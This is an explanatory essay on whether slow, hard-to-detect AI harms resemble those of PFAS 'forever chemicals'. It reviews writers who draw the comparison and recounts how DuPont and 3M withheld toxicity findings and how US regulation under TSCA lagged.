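# Lessons from PFAS regulation for slow and hard-to-detect harms from AI

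## What are PFAS, and why do people compare AI with them?

Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances, or PFAS, are a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals. Manufacturers have used them since the mid-twentieth century in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing, firefighting foam and electronics. People call them "forever chemicals" because they barely break down in nature. The public learned only after decades of use that some of them harm health, and by then PFAS were in drinking water and human blood across the world.

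Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) policy expect certain harms from AI to follow a similar course, with small effects on many people that go unnoticed for years and then prove hard to undo. They want governments to act before that point. The comparison with PFAS is recent, and writers have also compared AI with asbestos and plastics. Those who make these comparisons don't all fear the same harms or propose the same remedies.

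### The chemicals

All PFAS contain carbon-fluorine bonds, which are among the strongest in chemistry. Chemists discovered the first PFAS by accident in 1938, according to *Can chemistry fix what chemistry broke?* (Riis, 2026). Large-scale production began in the 1950s, the toxicologist Linda Birnbaum, a former director of the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, said on the University of Chicago podcast *Big Brains*. There is no settled count of PFAS. Legal Planet's *Everywhere and Forever All at Once* (2024) puts the number at about 15,000, and Birnbaum says that people who look for more tend to find them. Most research has focused on PFOA, which the chemical company DuPont used to make Teflon, and PFOS, which was used in firefighting foam and in 3M's stain repellent Scotchgard.

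The structure that makes PFAS useful also makes them last. Sunlight breaks down dioxins, another durable group of pollutants, in about ten years. Birnbaum knows of no natural process involving light, heat or oxygen that breaks down PFAS. Incinerators can break the carbon-fluorine bond in PFAS at around 1,200 degrees, but nobody has found a way to use this method on a contaminated river. Chemists call this property persistence, which means how long a substance or an effect remains after its source has gone.

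PFAS enter people mostly through food and drinking water, and some also persist in the body for years. Their half-life, the time it takes for half of a substance to leave the body, is five to ten years, compared with a couple of hours at most for aspirin. If the half-life is five years, a person who absorbs the same tiny amount every day eventually carries about seven years' worth, and a quarter of that is still there ten years after the last exposure. Over 97 percent of Americans have PFAS in their bodies, according to Dunn's *The Everywhere Chemicals*.

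The amounts of PFAS in water are so small that regulators measure them in parts per trillion, or billionths of a gram per litre. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) advised a limit of 400 parts per trillion in 2009 and 70 in 2016, then set a binding limit of 4 each for PFOA and PFOS in 2024.

Birnbaum describes fairly strong associations of PFAS with kidney and testicular cancer, along with raised cholesterol, liver damage and a weakened immune system. She mentions only a couple of early studies on heart disease. Most of this research concerns a handful of PFAS, chiefly PFOA and PFOS, and there is little data on most of the others. Cancers also appear long after exposure to their cause, a delay called latency. A patient who falls ill after years of drinking contaminated water cannot tell whether the water caused the illness.

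### The Tennant case

Hardly anyone outside science and industry had heard of PFAS when Wilbur Tennant, a cattle farmer near Parkersburg, West Virginia, went looking for a lawyer in the late 1990s. The journalist Mariah Blake tells the story in Bioneers' *What They Knew*. The Tennants had sold land for a landfill to DuPont, which ran a Teflon factory nearby. Their cows later began to sicken and die, and the family became convinced that the landfill was the cause.

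Tennant found Rob Bilott, a lawyer who had until then defended companies. Bilott took the case, and the lawsuit made DuPont's internal documents public. Together with papers from a later class action, they indicated that DuPont had knowingly contaminated local drinking water with PFOA and had kept its own findings about the chemical to itself for decades. But PFAS were still almost unknown to the general public when Blake came across the complaint in 2015. The following January, *The New York Times Magazine* profiled Bilott as "The Lawyer Who Became DuPont's Worst Nightmare" (Taft, *Bilott Featured in Articles and Interviewed in Several Podcasts on PFAS Issues*).

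The heavy exposure on the farm mattered a good deal, because a farmer can see a herd dying in one field, film it and take the evidence to a lawyer. The same chemical at a few parts per trillion in a city's water supply has no effect that a single household could notice, so no household would have had reason to sue. Writers who compare AI with PFAS are mostly worried about this second kind of harm.

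### Who compares AI with PFAS, asbestos and plastics

Computer chips contain PFAS, and in September 2026 the environmental organisation ChemSec warned that demand from AI and data centres could set off a "tidal wave" of new PFAS production, as reported in CHEM Trust's *New report warns that the “AI revolution” could drive a new wave* (2026). That warning is about pollution from the AI industry, whereas the comparison in this section is about what AI systems themselves might do to the people who use them, or on whom others use them.

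Few sources compare AI with PFAS specifically. Two focus on PFAS, a 2025 podcast episode and a 2026 essay, and neither is a research paper. The others make a related point using asbestos or plastics, and the earliest of these is a single remark at a medical conference.

"I think of machine learning kind of as asbestos," Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, said in Boston on 18 June 2019. *What if AI in health care is the next asbestos?* (2019), published by his research centre, the Berkman Klein Center, reported the remark. He made the comparison because asbestos turns up all over a building although the owner never decided to install it, and its bad effects may stay hidden until it is too late to remove it all. He was worried about health care, where hospitals were starting to rely on software that could fail in ways its users would not suspect. The Berkman Klein Center also reported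 an example he gave in 2020. MIT students had altered a few pixels in a picture of a cat, and Google's image software identified it as guacamole with 100 percent certainty, although people could still plainly see a cat.

By November 2023 Zittrain had widened the comparison to chatbots. In The Harvard Crimson's *Fifteen Questions* he called AI "extremely useful" and said that companies were adding it to all sorts of products where customers could not tell it was there. As an example, he said that when he chats with an airline's agent online, he does not know how much of the agent is a person. He expected that if a serious problem emerged, it would be very hard to retrofit everything, though he added that he was speaking as an optimist.

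He did not call for a particular rule. When asked in the same interview how governments should regulate AI, he said it would be difficult because people cannot agree on what they want, trust nobody to provide it, and want it now. Zittrain's book chapter on what he calls "intellectual debt" does more to explain why an AI system's faults might stay hidden for a long time. In it, he warns against relying on answers that work but that nobody can explain. Doctors had aspirin from the late nineteenth century, but scientists did not work out how it acts until the late twentieth. Machine learning produces such answers in large numbers. An engineer who does not know why a system works will also have trouble predicting when it will stop working.

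The first of the two works specifically about PFAS is *Forever Chemicals, Forever Consequences* (2025), a podcast interview with Bilott. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit organisation that criticises the design of social media and AI products, released it on 3 April 2025. In their introduction, the producers say that people are bad at predicting and responding to the harms of new technologies, especially when the harms are "slow-moving and invisible". They present PFAS as a cautionary tale about the need to deal with irreversible harms before they become permanent. They say there is only one chance to do this for AI, before the technology becomes "irreversibly entangled in our society".

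In the introduction, the producers offer no evidence for this strong claim beyond the PFAS story, and they don't specify which AI harms they mean. The accompanying notes give some hint of the remedies they favour. The notes include a clarification about EPA rules that require companies to test new chemicals before approval, and report that the Trump administration intended to roll back that review. The Center for Humane Technology also recommends earlier episodes there, including one about technology companies' use of the tobacco industry's methods for spreading doubt and one about a former OpenAI engineer who argued for employees' right to warn the public.

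Miranda Bogen, chief technologist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy organisation in Washington, wrote the fullest version of the comparison. Her essay, *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, appeared in her newsletter, Elicitation, around June 2026. She observes that people who choose an analogy for AI are usually also arguing about who should control it. Those who compare AI with nuclear weapons tend to want arms control and a small group of security-cleared experts, while those who compare it with electricity want investment and few restrictions. Bogen proposes the regulation of chemicals and radiation as a model because regulators there have spent fifty years dealing with early signs of harm, immature methods for measuring it, and powerful interests on every side of the measurement. She thinks AI policy now faces the same problem.

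Her central claim is that some AI harms resemble a low dose of a toxic substance. More exposure makes harm more likely, but only some of the exposed suffer it, and nobody can tell afterwards which of those cases the exposure caused. Her example is hiring software that repeatedly ranks certain candidates a little lower. The effect may be just as serious as that of outright rejection, which someone can see and contest, but it is far less visible.

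For example, suppose that a fair system would give an applicant a 10 percent chance of an interview for each job, and a slightly biased one gives 9 percent. Over a hundred applications, the applicant can expect nine interviews instead of ten. Luck alone commonly moves the total by three in either direction, so neither the applicant nor a lawyer looking at that one case can detect the loss. Across a million such applicants, however, applicants would lose about a million interviews. This harm is slow in the sense that matters for the PFAS comparison, because it builds up gradually across many people and is hard to notice or trace to its cause in any one of them.

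Bogen wants public-interest groups and governments to pay for the science of measuring AI harms, since the companies will otherwise choose the methods and may keep the results private, as chemical makers did. She wants policy to cover cumulative harms as well as sudden ones, and she points to two possible American models. One is lawsuits over toxic exposure, which have rules for cases where nobody can prove that the exposure harmed a particular person. The other is the Superfund programme for cleaning up contaminated sites. She also wants officials to separate the scientific estimate of a risk from the political decision to accept it. Finally, she does not want gaps in measurement to become an excuse for ignoring harms from simpler systems when there is already evidence of those harms. She grants that the analogy is imperfect, partly because AI models change far more easily than chemicals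 do.

This programme is more modest than the title suggests. Most of it would help regulators see a slow harm sooner, which would be useful even if the harm turns out to be small. None of it requires developers to hold back a product until someone has shown it to be safe.

Caroline Baxter comes closer to asking for safeguards in advance. In *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?*, published by Just Security in March 2026, she traces plastics from celluloid billiard balls in the late 1860s to the debris scientists found in the Sargasso Sea in 1972 and the particles researchers now find in human blood and brains. Her history includes Teflon, which is both a plastic and a PFAS. By the time the damage was clear, nearly every industry used plastic, and the United States responded with piecemeal laws and a non-binding national strategy. Baxter thinks AI is spreading in the same way,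 with the added difficulty that consumers cannot steer the market by refusing it, because almost 65 percent of Americans, she writes, do not recognise when they are using it.

She therefore wants an American law modelled on the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses. She also wants public education about AI, with libraries as a cheap place to provide it, and wants the government to plan in advance how much risk each sector will tolerate. One harm she names is that graduates may soon be unable to write an essay without AI. That example is a forecast, and her evidence on AI is much weaker than her evidence on plastics.

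The information scientist Chirag Shah had made a similar case in a debate in Paris in June 2025. By his own account in *Is AI the New Plastic?* (Shah, 2025), he argued that companies were building AI into health care, criminal justice and lending because it worked at the time, without knowing what decades of large-scale use would do. He expected biased data from the 2020s to still affect hiring decisions in 2040. His side won the debate. His remarks were the opening speech for one side of a set question, and they illustrate the argument more than they test it.

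In Pluralistic's *Code is a liability (not an asset)* (2026), Cory Doctorow, a novelist and critic of the technology industry, compares software written by AI to asbestos. He argues that the world around a program keeps changing, so code that works when it is released may hide faults that appear only when somebody puts it to a new use. His example is location software that reported the centre of the continental United States when it could not locate a device. This default was harmless until people began using such software to hunt for stolen phones, which sent furious strangers to a house in Kansas. Doctorow warns that if AI multiplies the amount of code that nobody has thought through, later generations will spend their working lives on "digital asbestos removal". The weakest part of his argument is his view that AI cannot do software engineering, which was a judgement about the systems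 of January 2026. His point about hidden faults holds without that view, provided that people deploy code faster than anyone can check it.

By April Doctorow had applied the metaphor to jobs. In Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), he fears that employers will replace workers with AI that does the work badly, that the AI companies will then go bankrupt and switch their systems off, and that by then the workers will have scattered and their know-how will be lost. He dismisses worries about superhuman AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had urged him to take seriously during a panel in Montreal. His remedies target corporate power, and he wants publicly owned, auditable digital infrastructure. He and Zittrain both describe something that is easy to install and very hard to remove, but their views otherwise have little in common.

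### The argument in premises

All of these comparisons except Doctorow's rest on roughly the following reasoning, though none of the writers sets it out in steps.

1. Some harms from AI are slow harms: they build up gradually across many people and are hard to notice or to trace in any one of them.
2. Convincing evidence of such harms will arrive only after people and institutions have adopted the technology widely.
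3. By then the adoption, or the damage from it, will be very costly to reverse.
4. It is better to pay now for safeguards that may turn out to be unnecessary than to pay later for harm that nobody can undo.
5. Therefore governments should put safeguards in place before the evidence is complete.

The writers leave the fourth step mostly unstated, but the argument fails without it. A reader could accept that AI does slow harm, that proof will come late and that removal will be expensive, and still conclude that the benefits in the meantime are worth it. Asbestos, plastics and PFAS were all very useful, as Zittrain, Baxter and Bogen each acknowledge. How much a society should spend to avoid a harm it cannot yet measure depends on the size of the harm, the cost of the safeguard and how much delay the safeguard would cause. None of those figures for AI can be derived from the history of PFAS.

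Doctorow's disagreement with Bengio is relevant to the same step. Bengio held that the mere possibility of disaster made it irresponsible not to prepare. Doctorow thought this sounded like Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite and the sacrifice is small. He objected by asking how anyone would know that they had lost the bet. He was talking about superhuman AI, but it is fair to ask the same of anyone who wants protection against a harm that has not yet become apparent. A regulator who acts early needs to say what finding would justify relaxing the rule.

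The first three steps are factual claims, and the chemical history supports them only indirectly. It shows that all three can be true at once of a profitable and popular product, which people in the 1960s might have thought far-fetched, but it doesn't show that they are true of AI. Zittrain, Baxter, Bogen and the Center for Humane Technology picked their examples from substances that turned out badly. Plenty of other materials spread just as fast and did no comparable damage, so only evidence about AI can show whether it belongs with the harmful ones.

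The writers also emphasize different steps. Bogen writes mostly about slow harm and late evidence. Zittrain and Baxter are chiefly concerned with how hard it is to remove a technology once it is widely embedded, and the Center for Humane Technology goes furthest, treating the entanglement as irreversible. If better measurement produced the evidence ten years earlier, much of Bogen's worry would ease, but Baxter's would remain because people in schools and offices would still have forgotten how to work without the software.

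## Why did it take decades to recognise the harm from PFAS?

DuPont launched the Teflon brand in 1949 and 3M launched Scotchgard in 1956, according to the physician Philippe Grandjean's chronology in *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time* (2026). Scientists outside the two companies learned only around 2000 that almost everyone had PFAS in their blood, and they did not publicly establish that PFOA harms people until 2011.

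The delay had several overlapping causes. PFAS take years to build up in the body, and for a long time university researchers could detect them but not identify them. The illnesses they contribute to are common and have other causes. By the time anyone investigated, there were hardly any people without PFAS in their bodies to compare patients with. Regulators and scientists tended to assume that untested chemicals were safe, and manufacturers withheld some of their own test results. Even if the law had required companies to publish their studies, the slow onset of disease would still have delayed recognition of the harm.

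### Build-up in the body

Toxicologists usually describe the build-up with a simple model. Suppose that a person takes in the same amount, I, every year, and that the body removes PFAS at a rate of k times the amount it holds, B. The amount then changes by I − kB per year, and after t years it is

B(t) = (I/k)(1 − e^(−kt)), where k = ln 2 / half-life.

If a person takes in PFAS at a steady yearly rate I and the body eliminates it at a rate k, the amount in the body rises quickly at first and then levels off at I/k, where yearly losses equal yearly intake. With a half-life of three years, k is about 0.23 per year, so the final level is a little over four years' intake. The body reaches half that level in three years and 90 percent of it in about ten. If the person then stops taking in PFAS, losing 90 percent of the load takes about ten more years.

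Researchers estimate half-lives by taking blood repeatedly from people whose main exposure has ended. *Half-Life of Serum Elimination of Perfluorooctanesulfonate, Perfluorohexanesulfonate, and Perfluorooctanoate* (Olsen, Burris and colleagues, 2007) followed 26 retired 3M workers for about five years. The logarithm of each worker's blood level fell roughly in a straight line over time, as the model predicts. *High serum PFAS levels in a population after exposure through drinking water* (Lyu, Harada and colleagues, 2026) compared the blood of 17 women in western Tokyo in 2020 and 2023, after the authorities there stopped using contaminated wells in 2019. Both studies also measured PFHxS, a related chemical that manufacturers have used as a substitute for PFOS. *Perfluorooctanoic acid serum concentrations and half-lives in a community* gives a further estimate for PFOA, from a community in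 New York State with contaminated water.

| People studied | Chemical | Half-life (years) | Years to reach 90% of final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired 3M workers, Olsen and colleagues | PFOA | 3.8 | 13 |
| | PFOS | 5.4 | 18 |
| | PFHxS | 8.5 | 28 |
| Tokyo residents, Lyu and colleagues | PFOA | 5.1 | 17 |
| | PFOS | 2.7 | 9 |
| | PFHxS | 5.6 | 19 |
| New York State residents | PFOA | 2.9 | 10 |

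The three-year example therefore fits PFOA in communities with contaminated water, while Birnbaum's range of five to ten years fits PFHxS better. PFAS with short carbon chains leave the body much faster, with half-lives of a few days to about a month, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Risk to human health related to the presence of perfluoroalkyl substances*.

The estimates vary partly because nobody's exposure stops completely. The Tokyo figures in the table are corrected for the PFAS that Japanese people generally carry. Without that correction, the half-life of PFOA in the same women was estimated at eight years, because they were still taking some in while their bodies removed it. The rate k also isn't quite constant. In the Swedish town of Ronneby, the half-life of PFOA appeared to be 2.1 years in the first year after the water was clean and 2.9 years later.

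Tests on laboratory animals were a misleading guide to how PFOS builds up in people. In monkeys, its half-life is about 200 days at most, roughly a tenth of its half-life in the retired workers. By the formula, the same daily dose per kilogram would build up to a level about ten times as high in a person as in a monkey, so anyone who compared daily doses alone would have underestimated the danger to people.

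The build-up of PFAS in the body explains only part of the delay. Assuming a half-life of 5.4 years, someone who took in a steady amount of PFOS from 1956 would have reached 90 percent of the final level by about 1974. Real intake grew along with production, and blood levels in most countries peaked in the late 1990s or early 2000s, according to *PFAS in the human body*, a draft by the PFAS Scientific Advisory Panel for the government of Jersey. But levels were already high enough by the mid-1970s for two researchers at the University of Rochester to find PFAS in people's blood.

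### Finding PFAS in blood

The discovery of PFAS in human blood grew out of research on fluoride, which American cities were adding to drinking water to protect teeth. Scientists wanted to know how much of it ended up in the blood. *The Discovery and Analysis of PFAS (‘Forever Chemicals’) in Human Blood* (Travis, 2024) traces the discovery to a disagreement over these measurements. Leon Singer and Wallace Armstrong in Minnesota had reported levels that Donald Taves, at Rochester, thought were about ten times too high. Taves eventually worked out that burning their samples to ash had released extra fluorine that had been bound to carbon. In 1968 he reported in *Nature* that 80 to 90 percent of the fluoride in a sample of his own serum appeared only after ashing. He suspected a large, stable fluorocarbon molecule, but he could not say which one or where it came from.

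Taves passed the problem to his doctoral student Warren Guy. By 1975 they had tested plasma from 106 people in five cities in New York State and Texas. People in cities with more fluoride in the water had more ordinary fluoride in their blood but no more of the carbon-bound kind, so the carbon-bound fluoride did not come from the fluoride in the water. Taves and Guy purified the unknown substance from 20 litres of pooled plasma and gave it to Wallace Brey, a specialist in nuclear magnetic resonance, which identifies molecules by how their atoms respond to a magnetic field. Brey's results closely resembled those for PFOA, except that one signal was at −114.3 instead of −120.2.

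In August 1975 Guy telephoned 3M and asked whether the substance might come from Scotchgard. "We plead ignorance," a 3M employee wrote in his record of the call. The company's staff told Guy that Scotchgard was a polymer and suggested that he test blood from New Guinea. By November the 3M chemist Richard Newmark had compared Brey's results with the company's own chemicals and found that they matched PFOS. 3M did not tell Guy or Taves, and in 1979 Guy was still writing that the substance was probably a derivative of PFOA.

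PFOS was also hard to measure in blood. The best method of the time, gas chromatography, works only on substances that evaporate. Chemists could convert PFOA into a form that did, but this failed with PFOS. The alternative was to measure all the carbon-bound fluorine in a sample together, which does not identify the chemicals it belongs to. In 1981, Jon Belisle of 3M published measurements of this kind from donors in rural China. He reported carbon-bound fluorine in nearly everyone and wrote that there was no conclusive evidence that it came mainly from industry. Chemists did not measure PFOS directly in small blood samples until the 1990s, when they combined liquid chromatography with mass spectrometry, which weighs molecules.

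3M used the new equipment in 1997. ProPublica's *How 3M executives convinced a scientist the forever chemicals she found* (2024) follows Kris Hansen, a chemist who had been at the company for about a year. 3M had hired an outside laboratory to measure PFOS in its workers. The laboratory used Red Cross blood as a clean comparison, but that blood seemed to contain PFOS too. Hansen's boss, Jim Johnson, asked her to find out whether this was a mistake. She tested blood from hundreds of people at more than a dozen blood banks, and every sample contained PFOS.

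Her managers suggested that her equipment was contaminated, so she cleaned the laboratory and later repeated the tests at the equipment maker's premises. She also needed blood without PFOS to show that her method could return a negative result. She found some among samples from rural China and in blood that doctors had collected before 3M made the chemical. Swedish blood from 1957 did contain PFOS. The chemical had evidently entered people's blood after 3M began selling products made with it.

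Hansen then learned about the work of the 1970s. According to her notes, Newmark told her that company lawyers had urged his laboratory not to admit that the substance was PFOS. Johnson later told Sharon Lerner of ProPublica that he had found PFOS in the blood of the general population in the late 1970s. 3M reported the blood results to the EPA in 1998 and to the press in 2000, when an executive called them a "complete surprise". Some of this account relies on memories of events decades earlier, but Travis reconstructs the 1975 match from 3M's dated records.

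Researchers outside 3M therefore lacked both a suitable instrument and a sample of the right chemical to compare with their own samples. No one had the instrument until the 1990s, but 3M could have named the chemical over the telephone in 1975. The technical problem remains, and an environmental chemist told The Analytical Scientist in 2026 that samples often contain far more carbon-bound fluorine in total than chemists can identify.

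### Common illnesses with many causes

Some harms from PFAS were noticed quickly. In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors described workers who had flu-like attacks after smoking cigarettes contaminated with Teflon, and by 1965 the condition was known as polymer fume fever. In 1973, researchers showed that an overheated Teflon pan could kill parakeets. Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) found these reports when they searched the medical literature for *The Devil they Knew*. In each case, the effect was unusual and the suspected cause was nearby.

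A doctor cannot tell from a diagnosis of high cholesterol, thyroid disease or kidney cancer whether PFAS contributed to it. Brad Creacey, a former Air Force firefighter who talked to ProPublica, had used foam containing PFOS since the 1970s. He later developed liver cysts, high cholesterol and thyroid cancer. PFOS may have contributed to any of these, but many people who have never handled the foam have them too. A blood test at diagnosis does not settle the question, because the level of PFAS in the body falls after exposure ends. If a chemical has a three-year half-life, only about a tenth of it remains after ten years.

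Researchers can only get round this by counting cases in large groups. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 people develop an illness over ten years, and that exposure raises this to 12. Among 500 exposed factory workers, we would expect six cases instead of five, but chance alone often changes such a number by two. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need about 43,000 exposed people and as many unexposed ones. *Emerging toxicological awareness of per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances* (DeWitt, Goldenman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the health project that eventually found the main links between PFOA and disease had data on nearly 70,000 people.

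The need for large samples could also serve as a reason to stop looking. In 1978 a DuPont physician was "disturbed" to find borderline liver results in 60 percent of 31 employees who worked with PFOA. He correctly pointed out that 31 people were too few for a valid conclusion, but Gaber and colleagues note that the company did not follow up with a larger study.

### No unexposed people to compare with

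Researchers who study a suspected poison normally compare exposed people with people who have had little or no exposure. PFAS soon spread so widely that no such comparison group remained. The Red Cross blood that puzzled 3M's laboratory was supposed to provide this comparison, but it contained PFOS too. Hansen could use old stored samples to show when PFOS first appeared in people's blood, but not whether it had made anybody ill.

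Researchers can still compare people with more PFAS in their blood to people with less and look for a dose–response relation. This can detect harm, but it misses part of it. For example, an illness might affect 100 in every 10,000 people with no PFAS in their blood, 110 with a low level and 120 with a high level. If everybody has at least the low level, researchers can only compare the two exposed groups, so they would find 10 extra cases per 10,000 at the high level when the true number is 20.

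Regulators did not always accept this kind of evidence. In 2013, Grandjean and a colleague used data on children's vaccinations to calculate that PFOS and PFOA might each weaken the immune response above about one microgram per litre of blood serum, a level that most people exceed. Officials at the US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry at first disregarded the result because the study had no unexposed control group. Grandjean objects in *Delayed discovery, dissemination, and decisions on intervention in environmental health* (2018) that nobody could have met this condition. He is right, but the officials also had a better reason for caution. Children with a lot of PFOS in their blood tend to have a lot of PFOA too, which makes it harder to tell which chemical does the damage.

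The choice of comparison group can also change a study's result. In her doctoral thesis, Katherine Raleigh compared 3M workers across six levels of exposure and found that the risk of prostate cancer rose with each level, though the trend was not statistically significant. In the published article, she and 3M staff compared the workers with the general population and reported no trend across four levels. Neither result is strong evidence about prostate cancer, but the general population was a poor baseline because it also had PFAS in its blood.

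### The assumption that untested chemicals are safe

In his 2018 paper, Grandjean blames part of the delay on what the US National Research Council calls the "untested chemicals assumption", the habit of treating a chemical as harmless until somebody shows otherwise. This seemed plausible for PFAS because they hardly react with anything, so it was natural to suppose that they would not react with the body either. Even a DuPont scientist, John Zapp, warned in 1962 that plastics posed more health problems than their chemical inertness might suggest, but most scientists considered PFAS biologically inactive until around 2000.

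An assumption like this tends to persist because few people pay for research on a substance that everyone thinks is harmless. Gaber and colleagues searched the PubMed database for papers on PFAS toxicity and found 595 up to 2002, only 66 of them from before 1980, and more than 2,500 from 2002 to 2020. Guy told ProPublica that he never followed up his discovery because he had no research money. He became a dentist, and Taves became a psychiatrist.

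The published record did contain some warnings, but little came of them at the time. Animal studies in the 1980s showed liver damage and tumours, and late in that decade one team wrote that PFOA might pose a severe health risk. Two mortality and liver studies of workers in the 1990s, one of them funded by 3M, found no clear disease, so by 1996 the literature contained some worrying results in rats but reassuring ones in people.

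A different starting assumption was possible, because it was obvious early on that these chemicals would last. Johnson told ProPublica that he understood "within 20 minutes" of seeing the structure of PFOS that it would not break down in nature. Steffen Foss Hansen, Bunde and colleagues (2024) argue in *Late lessons from early warnings on PFAS* that regulators gave too little weight to persistence as a warning in itself. Persistence doesn't show that a substance is toxic, but it is a good reason to test the substance early, because if it turns out to be toxic, stopping production will not end the exposure.

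### What the companies kept to themselves

Grandjean's 2018 case study follows one harm, damage to the immune system. It begins with a 1978 experiment for 3M, in which rhesus monkeys received daily doses of 3 to 100 milligrams of PFOA per kilogram of body weight for 90 days. All the monkeys on the highest dose died, as did three of the four on 30 milligrams. The researchers saw damage to the bone marrow, spleen and lymph nodes, which are all part of the immune system, but did not test whether the animals' immune systems still worked. They also stopped a parallel study of PFOS because monkeys were dying at every dose. A short review article mentioned the work in 1980, but the full reports did not reach the EPA, and through it the public, until 2000.

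The next evidence came from Frank Gilliland's 1992 medical thesis. He examined men who made PFOA and found that those with more PFAS in their blood had fewer white blood cells. He also noted that nobody had followed up the monkey study. A draft article from the same research concluded that PFOA might be affecting the workers' immunity. Company papers that later came out in a lawsuit include the remark that staff were working with the author on "some of the wording". No journal published the article.

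Academic researchers then studied the question from scratch. In 2009 a team reported that mice exposed to PFOS were more likely to die of influenza. In 2012, 34 years after the monkey experiment, Grandjean and colleagues published a study of 587 children whose antibodies they had measured after routine vaccinations. Children with twice the exposure to PFOS and PFOA had antibody levels up to 50 percent lower, and some had too few antibodies for lasting protection.

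Grandjean led the 2012 study and was an expert witness for Minnesota in its lawsuit against 3M, so his account is not neutral. However, the central finding has held up. In 2016 the US National Toxicology Program graded PFOA and PFOS as "presumed" hazards to the human immune system, one step below "known". In 2022 a committee of the US National Academies judged the evidence on antibodies sufficient. It is less clear how many extra infections result. Some studies link PFAS to more fever or more hospital stays in young children, while others, mainly of older children, find no such link.

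The organ damage found in monkeys in 1978 was a strong reason to test whether traces of PFAS in drinking water weaken children's response to vaccines, but the researchers most likely to run that test didn't know about the monkey results. The damage did not prove such an effect, because the monkeys had received enormous doses.

3M's handling of PFOS was similar. Its scientists fed the chemical to rats and monkeys in the late 1970s and found that a daily dose of 4.5 milligrams per kilogram could kill a monkey within weeks. An internal report in 1979 called PFOS "certainly more toxic than anticipated" and recommended longer studies. That year, executives consulted Harold Hodge, a toxicologist who had headed the Rochester department where Taves worked. He told them to find out whether the chemicals were in people. If levels were high and widespread and the half-life was long, he said, "we could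 have a serious problem". ProPublica reports that the official notes of the meeting omitted his warning. When Hansen began her tests 18 years later, nobody told her about the animal studies.

Gaber, Bero and Woodruff examined whether such episodes formed a pattern. They read all 39 documents in a collection at the University of California, San Francisco. Bilott had obtained the documents, which date from 1961 to 2006, through his lawsuits. The researchers checked each document for six ways industries influence science, which earlier research on tobacco, drug and other companies had identified. They also compared the dates of the PFAS companies' findings with the dates when similar findings appeared in the published literature.

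They found signs of four. Most of the evidence concerned the suppression of unwelcome results:

- In 1961 DuPont's chief toxicologist reported that Teflon materials enlarged the livers of rats even at low doses, and advised staff to handle them "with extreme care".
- By 1970 the company's laboratory had found PFOA highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when swallowed.
- In about 1981 DuPont learned that two of eight babies born to exposed employees had eye defects. It moved women away from the chemical and told its staff that it knew of no evidence of birth defects caused by it.

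The other three methods were shaping the research question, misleading the public and setting safety standards. DuPont's liver tests show how a company could shape the research question. After exposed workers had elevated results nearly four times as often as their colleagues, the company sent the samples to two laboratories, which agreed on the trend but defined the normal range differently. DuPont adopted the more generous definition and decided that there was no conclusive evidence of a problem. The paper found no sign in the archive that the companies had paid for favourable research or sent such research to officials. It describes their approach as "the production of silence" more than the manufacture of doubt.

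Thirty-nine documents are a very small sample of what two large corporations wrote in 45 years, and a lawyer who was suing one of the corporations had collected them. They can prove that something happened, but not how often. Evidence of the two missing methods may be in other files. Gaber and colleagues acknowledge that the collection is small and expect later documents to strengthen their findings. The thousands of records that Minnesota's attorney general released do, however, contain similar evidence about 3M.

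The paper's main claim, that the companies knew PFAS were toxic forty years before the public health community, needs qualifying. DuPont knew in 1970 that PFOA poisoned animals at high doses. In 2011, independent scientists established that people who had drunk small amounts of it for years had higher rates of certain diseases. These documents contain no sign that DuPont knew about this link in 1970, but the company knew enough to investigate and for decades had better means of doing so than anyone else.

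### Which delays were avoidable?

Some obstacles to recognising the harm were unavoidable. The chemicals built up slowly, the cancers took a long time to develop, and high cholesterol was already common. Until the 1990s it was also very hard to measure PFOS separately in an ordinary person's blood. These obstacles mattered least in the factories. In 1976 3M found 50 to 1,000 times the normal amount of carbon-bound fluorine in its staff, which its existing methods could easily detect. The two manufacturers could have begun long-term studies of their workers then, and Hodge urged 3M to do roughly that.

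There was no comparison group because the companies sold the products worldwide before anyone had studied them. If a manufacturer had stored blood from a few thousand people in 1950 and followed their health, it would have had a baseline. Hansen instead had to rely on old samples that happened to survive.

The longest avoidable delay was between the mid-1970s and 2000. If 3M had told Guy and Taves which chemical they had found, and had published the monkey studies, outside scientists would have known by about 1980 most of what they learned in 2000. They took another 11 or 12 years after 2000 to show harm in people, so at the same pace they would have shown it in the early 1990s, about twenty years earlier. Twenty years is probably an overestimate, because their instruments would have been poorer. But even ten years would have mattered, because 3M was making millions of pounds of PFOS and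 related chemicals a year throughout this period.

Disclosure alone would not have prevented all of the delay. The 1978 monkey report was in the EPA's public files from 2000, but none of the immune studies of the following decade cited it, and neither did the 2009 risk assessments by the EPA and the European Food Safety Authority. American companies had been required to report evidence of substantial risk under TSCA since the 1970s, yet 3M still left its early animal research out of its 1998 letter to the EPA. A duty to test addresses a different gap, because it obliges a company to look for harm, not just report what it has already found. After 1978 the obvious next step was to check whether PFOA or PFOS weakened an animal's response to infection, but nobody published such a test until the 2000s.

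## How did regulators respond to PFAS, and why so late?

3M told the EPA in 1998 that PFOS was in the blood of the general population, but the agency did not set a binding limit on any PFAS in drinking water until April 2024. Much of the delay came from TSCA, the main American law on industrial chemicals, under which officials needed some evidence of a risk before they could require a company to test for it. European law requires more of manufacturers, but most PFAS remain unregulated there too.

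### Chemicals already on the market in 1976

When Congress passed TSCA in 1976, it let companies keep selling the roughly 62,000 chemicals already on the market. The EPA put these chemicals on an inventory, and companies could go on making anything on the list without testing it or asking for permission. PFOA and PFOS had been in production for more than twenty years by then, so both qualified.

The EPA could still act against a listed chemical, but it had to make the case itself. Before it could order tests, it had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in large amounts and many people were exposed to it. It then had to write a formal regulation, which the manufacturer could challenge in court. To ban a chemical, it had to prove an unreasonable risk, weigh that risk against the chemical's economic value and choose the "least burdensome" remedy.

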